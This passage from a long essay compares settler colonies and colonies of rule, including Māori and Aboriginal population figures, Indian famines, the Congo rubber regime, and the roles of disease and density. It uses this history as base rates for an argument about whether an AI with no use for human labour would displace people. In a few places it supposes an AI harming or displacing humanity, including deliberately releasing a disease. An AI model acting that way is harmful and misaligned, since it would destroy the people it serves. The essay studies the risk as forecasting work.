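In New Zealand, scholars disagree over whether the Māori numbered 100,000 or twice that when James Cook arrived in 1769. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, prefer 100,000. They argue that a much larger population would mean people had reached the islands well before about 1250 or were far healthier than their skeletons suggest. They attribute the 100,000 figure to Cook, but Chapple (2019), in *250 years after Captain Cook's arrival, we still can't be sure*, traces it to a guess by Johann Forster, the naturalist on Cook's second voyage, who had seen only the thinly populated South Island.

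Chapple instead argues by analogy with medieval Iceland, which is colder than New Zealand and had 0.70 to 0.92 people per square kilometer some 450 years after its settlement. At the same density, New Zealand would have had 190,000 to 250,000 people. The analogy is loose, because Icelanders kept livestock and the Māori did not. Chapple concedes that the question needs more work and different methods. The Māori population had fallen 58 percent by 1896 if it started at 100,000, and 79 percent if it started at 200,000.

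A poor baseline matters less for India, Java and Nigeria, three of the colonies of rule. Historians estimate India's population in 1800 by working back from the first census, taken around 1871. By 1921 it was more than 318 million, well above any plausible starting figure. In Java, a British administration counted 4.6 million people in 1815. Later demographers thought the true number was between 7 and 10 million, because village heads had reasons to hide people from the tax collector. The 1930 census counted more than 41 million on Java and neighboring Madura. Nigeria's early totals were mostly officials' guesses. Its first full census, in 1952–53, counted about 30 million people. Better counting accounts for some of the increase since 1911, so a temporary fall around the conquest could have gone unrecorded.

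### Shrinking and being outnumbered

New Zealand's figures make it possible to separate the effects of native population decline and immigration. Pool and Kukutai report that there was one European for every 40 Māori in 1840. By 1860 the two populations were equal in size, and after 1874 Māori made up less than a tenth of the total population.

The Māori population was shrinking during those years, but immigration alone would have been enough to make it a minority. If 42,000 Māori were less than a tenth of the population in 1896, there were at least 378,000 other people. If the Māori population had stayed at its 1769 level, it would have been at most 21 percent of the total with a starting figure of 100,000, and at most 35 percent with a starting figure of 200,000.

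The same calculation for Australia gives a similar answer. Williams and colleagues estimate that settlers first outnumbered Indigenous people around 1847. If the Indigenous population had still been 2.51 million in 1901, their median estimate, it would have made up about 40 percent of the total, alongside 3.8 million settlers and their descendants. This assumes that just as many settlers would have come, which is doubtful because many came for land that would still have been occupied.

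Almost no colonizers settled permanently in the colonies of rule, so native people remained the majority even if their numbers fell sharply. Even if the Congo lost half its people, nearly everyone living there afterward was still Congolese. A forecaster who records only whether natives kept their majority would count the Congo as a good outcome.

### Recovery, and peoples wrongly called extinct

Native populations in all five settler colonies have grown a great deal since their low points. In New Zealand, many people had expected the Māori population to keep shrinking. In 1881, according to Pool and Kukutai, the scientist Alfred Newman called the disappearance of the Māori "scarcely subject for much regret". But their numbers rose at every census after 1900. Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck ran community health programs. In the 1950s, births exceeded deaths by more than 4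 percent of the population a year. By June 2025 there were about 932,300 Māori, or 17.5 percent of the country, according to Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026).

Some of the growth in these countries' native populations comes from changes in who is counted. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) explains that New Zealand's figure covers people who identify as Māori, which is different from having Māori ancestry. In the 2020 US census, 1.1 percent of people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 2.9 percent gave it alone or with another.

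The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2023) puts Australia's Indigenous population at 983,700 in June 2021, or 3.8 percent of the total. The Bureau's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population approaching 1 million* reports that this was 23.2 percent more than five years earlier, partly because people changed how they identified. Whether the population has returned to its 1788 size again depends on the baseline. The 2021 population is about three times Smith's figure but about 39 percent of the median from Williams and colleagues.

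The Tasmanians are the best-known example of a people wrongly declared extinct. When Truganini died in 1876, colonial writers called her the last of them. They overlooked the families of Aboriginal women and European seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the mainland. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart count at least 25 women living with sealers in 1831, on those islands and on Kangaroo Island farther west. Most Tasmanians who identify as Aboriginal today trace their ancestry to the Bass Strait communities, according to the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country*. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Rest of Tas* reports that the 2021 census counted 30,186 Indigenous people in Tasmania, 5.4 percent of its residents. That figure includes people whose families came from the mainland.

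The society the British found in Tasmania in 1803 did not survive, though its people have living descendants. Nobody now speaks any of the original languages as a mother tongue, and Aboriginal Tasmanians have had to piece together a new language from colonists' word lists.

The Beothuk of Newfoundland come closer to literal extinction. They numbered perhaps 500 to 1,000 when Europeans arrived. As fishing crews and settlers took over the coast, the Beothuk retreated inland, away from the fish, seals and seabirds they had depended on. Shanawdithit, the last person known to have lived among them, died of tuberculosis in St. John's in 1829. Some Mi'kmaq, a neighboring people, have family traditions of Beothuk ancestors, and in 2020 the geneticist Steven Carr reported that some living people have maternal DNA lineages closely matching those of Beothuk remains. The match could come from an older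 ancestor shared with other native peoples, so it is weaker evidence than the Tasmanians' family histories. The Beothuk very likely have living descendants, but no Beothuk community survived.

### Famine in the colonies of rule

India's rising census totals do not show its enormous losses of life. In 1769–70, a few years after the East India Company took over Bengal's taxes, drought led to famine there. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor soon afterward, thought the famine had killed a third of the population, which historians have often converted to ten million deaths. Other historians, notably Rajat Datta, argue for a much lower number. The Company continued to collect most of its revenue during the famine.

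Mike Davis's *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) collects estimates totaling 12.2 to 29.3 million deaths in the Indian famines between 1876 and 1902. Drought ruined the harvests, but merchants kept exporting grain and the government limited relief spending. In 1877 Sir Richard Temple, the official sent to control costs in the south, set the daily ration for men doing heavy labor on relief works at about a pound of grain and a small coin. In 1943, when India was a base for the war against Japan, another famine killed 2 to 3 million people in Bengal, by most modern estimates.

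Even the lower total for deaths in India in 1876–1902 is about as large as the highest estimate of the native population of the whole United States at contact. But those deaths were between about 4 and 12 percent of India's roughly 250 to 290 million people over 26 years, and births made up for them. The native populations of the settler colonies fell by more than half and took generations to recover. A forecaster would therefore rank India among the worst cases by number of deaths, but not by the proportion of a people lost.

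Estimates that include all early deaths, not only those in famines, are higher still and depend on what counts as a normal death rate. In a 2023 article, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel calculated about 50 million excess deaths in India between 1891 and 1920 by comparing those years with the 1880s. But mortality was already high under colonial rule in the 1880s, and when they used a healthier population as the standard, the figure was more than three times as large.

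Java and Nigeria had disasters too, but both populations were larger a generation later. About 200,000 Javanese died in the war of 1825–30 against the Dutch. From 1830 the colonial government made villages grow export crops such as sugar and indigo, and around 1850 famine and flight emptied parts of central Java. In Nigeria the 1918 influenza killed roughly half a million people.

### The Congo's rubber regime

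The Congo Free State is the only colony of rule in the table whose population probably fell for decades. Leopold claimed all land that his officials considered vacant, and in the early 1890s he reserved the ivory and wild rubber on it for the state and for companies he granted concessions to. Demand for rubber was rising quickly, first for bicycle tires and then for car tires. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tons in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901.

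Officials and company agents set each village a rubber quota instead of buying rubber at a market price, and they earned bonuses for what the village delivered. Men had to tap vines in the forest and walk farther each year as the nearest ones were exhausted. To make them go, armed guards held their wives hostage, often with little food. If a village refused or fell short, soldiers burned it and shot people. Officers who suspected their men of wasting ammunition on hunting demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, and some soldiers cut hands off living people to reach the required number.

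Shooting probably caused a minority of the deaths. Men who spent most of the month collecting rubber could not clear fields, villages had to hand over food to the soldiers, and families who fled into the forest left their crops behind. Hungry and displaced people then died of sleeping sickness, smallpox and dysentery, and fewer children were born. In 1903, the British consul Roger Casement found fewer than 600 people at Lukolela, down from about 5,000 in 1887. Those he questioned blamed sleeping sickness, lack of food and officials' demands.

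Nobody knows how many died in the country as a whole. The best-known number, 10 million, comes from Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). A Belgian commission judged in 1919 that the population had halved, and a count in the 1920s found about 10 million people, so Hochschild inferred that another 10 million were missing. That figure includes children who were never born as well as people who died. The commission had no earlier census to support its estimate.

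Later work points to a smaller loss. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, projecting back from better colonial data, estimated a decline of between one and five million. The historian Jan Vansina, who had once accepted that the population halved, later studied the Kuba kingdom. Its population grew until about 1900 and then fell by a quarter by 1919, mostly because of disease. The Kuba may not be typical, since the rubber companies treated some regions much worse than others. But even the lowest national estimate is a loss of one million people under rulers who needed Congolese labor.

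### The three outcomes

All nine populations lost self-rule. The four colonies of rule, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Congo, became independent between 1945 and 1960, with governments drawn from the native majority. No native people in the five settler colonies has regained control of the whole country, although many now govern some of their own land and affairs. A forecaster who relies on the settler colonies would therefore expect a loss of self-rule to be permanent, while one who relies on the colonies of rule would expect it to be temporary.

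The number of colonies that suffered severe population loss depends on the threshold. If "severe" means losing at least half the native population, all five settler colonies qualify, even with the table's lowest estimates of population at contact. Among the colonies of rule, only the Congo might qualify, and only with the highest estimate of its original population. If the threshold is a tenth, the Congo qualifies on most estimates, and the famine-struck parts of India may qualify for shorter periods.

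These are not yet base rates, because the nine cases were chosen for being easy to classify, and colonies with a less typical history are often harder to classify. The cases are also not independent. Britain ruled eight of the nine for at least part of the period, though Java only briefly, and Tasmania and mainland Australia are now the same country.

No country in the table lost its entire native population. But each of the larger settler colonies had hundreds of separate peoples, and one of them can disappear without it being visible in the national total. Canada's native population fell by 54 to 95 percent and then recovered, but that total includes the Beothuk, whose society ended. A forecaster who counts peoples instead of countries will find at least one society that ended, and probably many more.

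## Colonies that fit neither category

Many colonies are harder to classify than Australia or India. In four African colonies, settlers took much of the best land and relied on Africans to work it. In Mexico and Peru, the Spanish wanted workers, but most of the native people died. In Fiji, the planters largely did without native workers, yet Fijians kept most of their land. On a few small islands, the colonizers wanted only a crop, a mineral or an airfield.

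### Settler minorities in Africa

The Dutch East India Company founded Cape Town in 1652 to supply its passing ships, so South Africa began as neither a settler colony nor a colony of rule. The farmers who spread inland wanted both land and workers to herd their cattle and bring in their harvests. In the eighteenth century smallpox killed a large share of the Khoikhoi, the herding people of the western Cape, and many survivors became servants on white farms. Settler militias killed many of the San, who were hunter-gatherers. But the more numerous farming peoples to the east survived in great numbers, and Marx notes that the settlers became more outnumbered as the colony expanded. The 1911 census counted about 1.3 million whites and 4 million Africans in a population of 6 million.

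According to Schayegh, Wolfe called South Africa a colony with settlers, not a settler colony, and historians of the country have challenged this. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley objects to Wolfe's view of Africa as a whole. He argues, according to the summary in Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe* (2017), that settlers wanted African land as well as labor, and that Wolfe's emphasis on labor plays down what the settlers did.

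South African law supports Kelley. In 1913 the white parliament barred Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country. The reserves were too small to support everyone, so many men had to leave to work for wages on farms and in mines. A historian who scores South Africa separately for land and labor will find it hard to assign this law to one score, because it served both purposes.

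White South Africa could not do without African workers, but employers did not need the labor of any particular people. A mine owner could replace a Zulu miner with one from Mozambique. When the gold mines ran short of African workers, their owners brought in Chinese laborers, most of whom arrived in 1904 and went home in 1910. Over the next decade, Schayegh reports, the mines employed about 263,000 "foreign native labourers" from outside South Africa, under many of the same restrictions.

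Algeria had about as many settlers. France invaded in 1830 without a clear plan for the country, and large-scale settlement began in the late 1840s, when the government sent about 14,000 poor Parisians to farm there. Marx puts the peak number of settlers at more than a million, and Schayegh notes that from the late nineteenth century most of them were of Spanish, Italian or Maltese origin. Heyberger's *Stature, nutritional availabilities and population censuses in 19th-century Algeria* reports that by the end of that century the French had taken two million hectares of farmland, about a quarter of the best land in the fertile north, and another 5.7 million hectares of pasture and forest. The French also made Algerians pay most of the taxes, including some inherited from the Ottomans.

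The conquest killed people mainly by destroying their food. French columns seized or burned the grain and herds of whole tribes, and hunger and cholera followed. In an interview with Retronews (2025), the historian Alain Ruscio estimated that 400,000 to 500,000 Algerians died between 1830 and 1852, or 10 to 12.5 percent of a population of 4 million. Only about 10,000 of them were soldiers of the two main resistance leaders. Ruscio draws on the work of the demographer Kamel Kateb, who put the deaths up to 1872 at about 825,000. *L'Algérie et les Algériens sous le système colonial* (Meynier 2014) gives a lower estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 or more deaths from the conquest itself, and at least as many again from the breakdown of the rural economy, especially in the famine of 1868.

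What share of the population this was depends on the starting figure, which is disputed, as it is for Australia. The Map as History's *Algeria* estimates that the population fell from about 3 million in 1830 to just over 2 million in 1872, a loss of roughly 30 percent, then recovered to 4 million by 1901. Kateb and others put the 1830 population at 4 million or more. A few estimates put it below 2 million, which would mean almost no lasting fall.

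Heyberger tried to settle the matter using the heights of Algerian volunteers in the French army, because people who eat well as children grow taller. On the lower estimates, the population grew very fast after 1872 while harvests did not, so each person had less grain and volunteers should have become shorter. But men born in the 1870s were about two centimeters taller than men born in the 1840s. Their heights matched the food supply only when Heyberger used the higher population estimates, so he put the 1830 population at 4.2 million or more. Heights had already begun to rise among men born in the 1860s, perhaps because so many people died in the famine that the survivors had more to eat.

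The evidence is weak. The volunteers came mostly from the rural poor, and chance alone would produce a link between food and height as strong as Heyberger's about 7 percent of the time. Subtracting the 1872 count from Heyberger's starting figure gives a loss of half, but this overstates the loss if, as Heyberger thinks, the 1872 count was also too low.

A loss of around 30 percent would put Algeria between the clear cases, worse than anything known for India, Java or Nigeria as a whole but below the lowest estimate for any of the five clear settler colonies. The settlers' fate was also unusual. During the war of independence, from 1954 to 1962, the French held two million peasants in camps, according to Schayegh, and graffiti aimed at settlers read "the suitcase or the coffin". When France gave up the country in 1962, most settlers left within months. Barclay, Chopin and Evans (2017), in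 *Settler colonialism and French Algeria*, argue that this exodus has limited interest in Algeria among scholars who think of settler colonialism as a lasting structure. Algeria should interest forecasters because it shows that a million settlers could hold a country for more than a century and still lose it.

A private company founded Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, by sending in armed pioneers in 1890 to look for gold. The gold was disappointing, so the company turned to selling land to farmers. In 1923 Britain let the settlers elect their own government, although by Marx's figures there were only about 34,000 settlers and some 900,000 Africans. In 1930 that government reserved about half the country for whites. It also taxed Africans in cash, which most could earn only by working for whites. The African population still grew to around 7 million by independence in 1980.

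Kenya was similar, with fewer settlers. The British took the cool highlands for European farmers, and Khan (2021) explains in *Exodus* that they built the colony mainly on agricultural settlement, not trade. But the settlers the government picked were mostly too rich and upper-class to have ever farmed. They depended on African workers from the start, and Schayegh notes that some Kikuyu and other African leaders forced their own people to supply the labor. Kenya had fewer than 10,000 Europeans in 1921 and about 60,000 at the peak. Famine, smallpox and cattle disease killed many Africans around the time the British arrived, but nobody knows how many because officials' early population figures are guesses. The first proper census, in 1948, counted more than 5 million Africans.

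The British refused Kenya's settlers a parliament of their own, while Southern Rhodesia's settlers had one for more than half a century. Sorted by who governed, Southern Rhodesia is a settler colony and Kenya is a colony of rule. This distinction probably misses what mattered most in both places, since in each a few white farmers held the best land and Africans did most of the work.

### Mexico and Peru

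Marx describes Spanish America as a mixed form, part settlement and part domination of the native population. In the first decades after the conquest, central Mexico was closer to a colony of rule. Hernán Cortés's men had conquered an empire whose farmers already paid tribute, and they wanted that tribute and the farmers' labor for themselves. Half a century later, still only some tens of thousands of Spaniards lived in the country.

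Meanwhile, most of the people the Spanish ruled had died. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 range from about 5 million to the 25 million that Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah calculated from tribute records. Around 1600, only about a million native people were left, a loss of 80 to 96 percent. Smallpox arrived with the conquest, and epidemics in 1545 and 1576 were at least as deadly.

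Noble David Cook estimated in 1981 that Peru's native population fell from about 9 million in 1520 to 600,000 in 1620, a drop of 93 percent. Other scholars give lower figures for 1520. Peru is an especially clear case of colonizers who wanted native labor over a long period. From the 1570s, the Spanish authorities drafted about one in seven adult men each year from a wide belt of highland provinces to work at the silver mountain of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. The draft lasted more than two centuries, and many villagers fled their home provinces to escape it.

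Native people were still the majority in Mexico and Peru when Spanish rule ended in the 1820s. Both countries therefore resemble India in the makeup of their populations, although their population loss was closer to that of Australia and the United States. Premise 1 of the argument about AI holds for both places, but this is not reassuring, because the Spanish demand for workers did not prevent the deaths, most of which were probably caused by epidemics.

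### Fiji

In Fiji the colonizers had little use for native labor, and native people kept their land. European cotton and sugar planters had begun buying land before Fijian chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874. Arthur Gordon, the first resident governor, feared that the Fijians would die out if planters broke up their villages. He stopped land sales and governed through the chiefs. Fijians still own more than four-fifths of the land.

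Planters in Fiji needed workers and brought them from India. Wolfe writes that colonists there disparaged Fijians as cannibals who had to be replaced by indentured South Asians. About 60,000 Indians came between 1879 and 1916, and many stayed. Europeans remained few, with under 4,000 in 1921.

Fijians numbered perhaps 150,000 in 1874. Measles killed about 40,000 of them the next year, and by 1921 their population had reached its low point of about 84,000, around 44 percent below the 1874 figure. By 1946 Indians slightly outnumbered Fijians. Fijians later regained their majority, partly because many Indians emigrated after the military coups of 1987.

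Whether Fiji counts as a settler colony therefore depends on how we classify the Indians. Wolfe defined everyone who is not native as a settler. By that definition, settlers outnumbered natives in 1946, and Fiji was a settler colony by population share. But Wolfe also held that Fijian society had been able to accommodate the newcomers, and he did not describe Australia that way. If the Indians are a third group, Fiji was a colony of rule, governed by a few thousand Europeans.

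Sorting colonies by their aims does not settle how to classify Fiji, because the planters and the governor wanted different things. Like settlers in New South Wales, the planters wanted native land but not native labor, and they did not get their way. Fiji is therefore one of the better counterexamples to the idea that a people whose work is not needed will lose its land, but it is a single case, in which an unusual governor happened to outrank the planters.

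### Islands taken for a product or a site

On some islands, the colonizers wanted neither to settle nor to rule the inhabitants. In the early seventeenth century, the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, were the world's only source of nutmeg. The Dutch East India Company first tried to buy the whole crop by treaty, but the Bandanese kept selling to other merchants, who often paid better and brought the rice and cloth the islanders needed. In 1621 the Company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with about 2,000 men. The islands' population fell from about 15,000 to perhaps 1,000. Dutch soldiers killed many, others starved in the hills, and the Company shipped hundreds to Batavia, now Jakarta. Some escaped by boat to the Kei Islands, where their descendants still speak Bandanese.

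The Company still needed workers to pick the nutmeg. It divided the groves into 68 plots, leased them to Dutch planters and supplied the planters with enslaved people from elsewhere in Asia. It kept a small number of Bandanese, who knew how to tend the trees. It removed the rest because they would not sell on its terms and it could get other workers.

Banaba, an island of six square kilometers in the central Pacific, was largely made of phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer. In 1900, when about 500 Banabans lived there, a British company got two islanders to sign away the mining rights for 999 years at £50 a year. The company and its successor, which the British, Australian and New Zealand governments owned, brought in most of their miners from other islands and from Asia. During the Second World War the Japanese occupied Banaba and deported most of its people. In 1945 the British collected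 about 700 surviving Banabans and, instead of taking them home, settled them on Rabi, an island in Fiji about 2,000 kilometers away that officials had bought with the Banabans' royalties. Mining continued until 1979 and stripped about nine-tenths of Banaba's surface. Most Banabans still live on Rabi.

The third case is the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Britain removed the whole population, some 1,500 to 2,000 people, between 1968 and 1973 so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Officials barred islanders visiting Mauritius from returning, let supplies run down, and then shipped the remaining people to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many fell into poverty. The Chagossians' ancestors had come as enslaved and indentured plantation workers from the late eighteenth century on, so they were not native in the way the Bandanese were,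 but they had no other home. The base employs contract workers from abroad, many of them Filipinos.

In each of these places, the colonizer wanted something on or under the land, got its labor elsewhere, and emptied the islands of their people. They could belong to a third category, *resource enclaves*, which are small territories that an outside power takes for one resource or a site, with little need for the inhabitants.

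But people remember these islands because of the removals, so they are a poor sample of enclaves. The same British, Australian and New Zealand commission mined the same kind of phosphate on Banaba and on Nauru, some 300 kilometers away. In 1964 the Nauruans turned down an offer to resettle them off the Australian coast, and their island became independent in 1968. Britain took Hong Kong Island for its harbor in 1841, when it had about 7,500 inhabitants, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese people moved there over the following decades. A harbor may attract people instead of displacing them, because it creates work for dockworkers and shopkeepers.

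Even a fair sample of three cases would prove little. If colonizers removed the inhabitants from only half of all such enclaves, a historian who picked three at random would still find three removals one time in eight.

The outcomes also differ greatly. The Company killed or drove out more than nine-tenths of the Bandanese, whereas few Chagossians died during their removal and there are several times as many of them today. The harshest case is also the oldest, and by 1970 a massacre would have done a European government much more political damage. A forecaster who codes all three as "removed" will miss the difference between exile and near-destruction.

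### Two categories, three or a scale

The table shows how each of the four tests classifies the ten hard cases, with "settler" for settler colony and "rule" for colony of rule. Under the population share test, a place is a settler colony if incomers became the majority. Under the result test, it is one if the native people permanently lost their majority or their home.

| Colony | Colonizers' aims | Population share | Who governed | Result |
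|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Both land and labor | Rule | Settler from 1910 | Rule |
| Algeria | Both, but mainly land | Rule | Disputed | Rule |
| Southern Rhodesia | Both land and labor | Rule | Settler from 1923 | Rule |
| Kenya | Both land and labor | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Central Mexico | Rule | Rule | Rule | Rule until the 1820s |
| Peru | Rule | Rule | Rule | Rule until the 1820s |
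| Fiji | Disputed | Depends on the Indians | Rule | Rule |
| Banda Islands | Neither | Settler, if enslaved workers count | Rule | Settler |
| Banaba | Neither | Settler after 1945 | Rule | Settler |
| Chagos Islands | Neither | Settler after 1973 | Rule | Settler |

Algeria's classification is disputed if the test is who governed, because Paris appointed the governor, but the settlers elected members of the French parliament and, as Marx explains, gained the upper hand over the military administration after nearly 40 years. Population share gives the worst results, because it counts contract miners on Banaba and American sailors on Diego Garcia as settlers, though none of them meant to stay. Only the colonizers' aims distinguish the enclaves from other colonies.

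Using only two categories puts as many cases as possible in each and makes the result easy to explain, but it means forcing ten awkward colonies into one or the other. This matters most for the four African colonies. In all five clear settler colonies, incomers replaced the native people as the majority. If South Africa, Algeria, Southern Rhodesia and Kenya also count as settler colonies, that becomes five out of nine. If they count as colonies of rule, the contrast between the groups stays as sharp as before, but partly because the historian has kept colonies where settlers didn't become the majority out of the settler group.

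*Three categories*, with the enclaves in their own group, avoid calling Diego Garcia either a settler colony or a colony of rule. But the third group has only three members, with fewer than 20,000 people in all, and each was included because its people were forced to leave. A forecaster would learn more by searching for every island, port and mine that an empire took for a single purpose, including those where little happened, than from any amount of analysis of these three.

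The alternative is to give up categories and place every colony on a *scale of labor dependence*. One way to define it is

labor dependence = income from native people's work and taxes ÷ colonizers' total income from the colony

Java would score close to 1, and the Chagos Islands would score 0 once the base was there. The African settler colonies would fall somewhere between. The scale has a place for every case, and a small disagreement about Kenya would change its score slightly instead of moving it to another category. The scale also suits the argument about AI, because an AI with no use for human workers would score 0.

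Nobody has the accounts needed to calculate the scores, so two historians might reasonably give Algeria 0.4 and 0.7. A score calculated late in a colony's history would also partly reflect how many native people had died. The formula cannot distinguish a colony that needed its own native people from one that needed cheap workers from anywhere, as South Africa's mines did.

Labor dependence seems to predict whether a people remained the majority in their own country much better than it predicts how many of them died. People near the top of the scale generally remained the majority, and people near the bottom generally did not, with Fiji as the main exception. Deaths follow no such pattern. Mexico, Peru, India and Java are all near the top, but Mexico and Peru lost most of their people while India and Java had no lasting fall in population. The Chagossians are at the bottom, and most of them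 survived. A single line through the 19 clear and hard cases would therefore summarize who lost their land fairly well, but not how many died.

Three categories suit a forecast better than two categories or a scale. A scale requires more precision than the records allow, and two categories put the enclaves in groups where they don't belong. The forecaster should count the four African colonies once as settler colonies and once as colonies of rule, and give both results. Mexico and Peru belong with the colonies of rule despite their terrible losses, because moving them out would mean sorting by outcome. Fiji is best classified by the planters' aims, as a settler colony in which the settlers mostly failed to get the land. The forecast should list the enclaves by name, along with Nauru, without giving a percentage.

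## How much of the difference disease and population density explain

The five clear settler colonies shared more than settlers who wanted land. Before Europeans came, Australia, Tasmania, New Zealand, Canada and the United States were thinly populated, mostly temperate, and isolated from the diseases of Europe and Asia. India, Java and Nigeria were more crowded and mostly tropical, and their people had lived with those diseases for centuries. So native peoples might have fared very differently in the two groups even if all the colonizers had wanted the same thing.

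That possibility casts doubt on premise 3 of the argument about AI, that the colonizers' aims caused much of the difference. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the kind of colony founded and the fate of its natives. If there is one, aims and outcomes can be correlated even if the aims didn't cause the outcomes.

Three main factors may explain why Europeans settled some colonies and only ruled others. Smallpox, measles and other introduced diseases killed native people who had no immunity, leaving too few survivors to keep settlers from taking their land. Malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans in much of the tropics, which kept settlers out and left the few who went there to live off the people already present. A dense, organized population was hard to drive off its land, and it gave colonizers workers and a tax system to take over.

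An AI would not accidentally expose people to a disease that was new to them, so any part of the difference that came from disease does not apply to a forecast about AI. (An AI that released a disease on purpose would be acting on its aims.) The part that came from colonists wanting land and having no use for the people living on it might apply.

### Where Europeans expected to die

The best-known evidence about European deaths comes from a paper on why some former colonies are rich. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) argues that Europeans settled where they could survive and brought secure property rights with them, that elsewhere they set up governments to extract wealth, and that both kinds of institution lasted. *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (Johnson, 2025), a lecture for the Nobel Prize that the three economists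 shared in 2024, still builds on this theory.

To measure the danger, they collected death rates for European soldiers, sailors and bishops from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. Europeans did not know what caused malaria, but they knew where people died of fever. The Sierra Leone Company lost 72 percent of its European settlers in 1792–93, their first year. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts turned down an island in the Gambia River because too many of them would die, and Britain chose Australia instead. (The article dates the committee to 1795, but it sat in 1785, before the first convicts sailed.)

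The economists divided 64 former colonies into four groups by death rate. In the healthiest group, people of European descent made up 32 percent of the population in 1900, on average. In the other three, in order of rising death rate, they made up 26, 8 and 0.5 percent. Across a larger set of 73 countries, the death rate alone accounts for 31 percent of the variation in the European share.

The same diseases did far less harm to native adults, who had mostly caught them as children and survived. Indian soldiers serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000 a year, while British soldiers there died at 70 to 170 per 1,000. Malaria can therefore help explain why few Europeans settled in India, but not why so many native people died in Australia.

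In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, which reused the title of the economists' paper, Albouy (2008) argued that their data were unsound. The economists had assigned 36 of the 64 countries a death rate from another country, and had mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who tended to die at higher rates. Once Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and modern property rights was too weak to rely on.

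In a reply with the same title, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of their sample. They also traced much of the result to one country, Gambia, which had a recorded death rate of 1,470 per 1,000 a year. A rate can exceed 1,000 because the calculation assumes that the army replaces each dead soldier, and the replacements die too. When they capped every rate at 250, the link reappeared even among the 28 countries in Albouy's smallest sample. The cap is reasonable because a one-in-four chance of dying in the first year would deter nearly any settler, so a higher risk would hardly change the decision.

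Most of this dispute is about property rights today, which matter little for the fate of native peoples. But the 31 percent figure depends on the same death rates, so it is only as reliable as they are. The evidence that Europeans avoided places like Sierra Leone does not depend on that figure.

South Africa shows the limits of this explanation. In the economists' data, about 15 per 1,000 European soldiers died there each year, roughly the same rate as in Canada and the United States. Yet Europeans never became the majority. Besides Africans' immunity to European diseases, Marx points to the stability of African social and political systems and to malaria, which confined Europeans in southern and eastern Africa to the uplands.

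### Dense and organized societies

A second article by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), divided 91 former colonies into a sparser and a denser half by their population density in 1500. The sparser half averaged 0.8 people per square kilometer, and the denser half averaged 9.1. By 1900 Europeans made up 18.7 percent of the population in the sparser colonies and 4.7 percent in the denser ones.

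Their explanation is mostly about profit. Colonizers could force a large population to work in mines and on plantations, and could often take over an existing tax or tribute system. Sparse regions had less to extract and more room to settle. But malaria and yellow fever were common in many of the densely populated places, so some of the gap between 18.7 and 4.7 percent may come from the danger these diseases posed to Europeans. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) calls the density figures "highly flawed" because they do not properly measure how many people lived on farmable land.

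One of their examples is Buenos Aires, which a large Spanish expedition founded in 1536 at the mouth of the Río de la Plata. The people nearby were few and mobile, and the Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to grow food. The Spaniards began to starve, abandoned the town and retreated upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay. The native people there were more numerous and partly settled, and the Spaniards enslaved them. Spain later colonized Argentina with more European settlers and little forced labor.

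The same expedition wanted native labor in both places and could get it in only one. Colonizers' aims were therefore partly a response to the people they found, which makes it harder to separate the effect of aims from the effect of density. A sparse population may lead colonizers to give up on native labor and want only the land, and that aim may then lead them to push the natives out. In that case density affects the natives through the colonizers' aims, which statisticians would call a *mediator*. If the gap in outcomes shrinks when a researcher compares only colonies of equal density, that does not show that aims did not matter.

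Density also affects the outcome regardless of anyone's aims. A million immigrants will outnumber half a million natives but not twenty million, and twenty million are harder to expel.

Arias and Girod (2012), in *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, recorded how native societies in 444 territories across the Americas were run fifty years before the first European expedition reached each one. In the most hierarchical societies, such as the Aztec heartland, leaders drafted workers in rotation and sent tribute to an outside ruler. Leaders in the least hierarchical societies could do neither regularly. Arias and Girod also recorded what sort of labor colonists used fifty years after settling. They classed labor as "assigned" if officials or conquerors compelled native people to work for little or no pay.

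| Native hierarchy before contact | Territories with assigned native labor | Territories with free, paid labor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 70% |
| Medium | 59% | 45% |
| High | 88% | 12% |

Arias and Girod found that territories with high hierarchy were 37 percentage points more likely to have assigned labor than those with low hierarchy, and 40 points less likely to have free labor, after controlling for minerals, sugar, tobacco, climate, altitude and distance to a port. Some territories had both kinds of labor. The results changed little when they added population density or settler mortality, but they had those figures only for whole countries.

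Their explanation is that native rulers saved the colonizers work. Cortés replaced the top of the Aztec state and kept most of the rest, including farmers who could not easily leave their land. The nomadic Chichimecs of northern Mexico could flee or fight, and the Spanish pacified some of them only by promising food, clothing and land. Where colonists found silver or good sugar land but no hierarchy to take over, they often brought in enslaved Africans, who did not know the country and found it harder to escape.

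All the native peoples in this study were new to smallpox and measles, so a difference in immunity between continents cannot explain the pattern, as it could in a comparison of Australia with India. But the study measures how colonists obtained labor, not how many native people survived.

The colonizers themselves may also explain some of the difference. At the same level of native hierarchy, British territories were about 55 percentage points more likely than Spanish ones to have free labor. That could reflect different aims, but the British also generally arrived later, when many native people had already died, and often took places that the Spanish had not thought worth occupying.

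### Testing the explanations together

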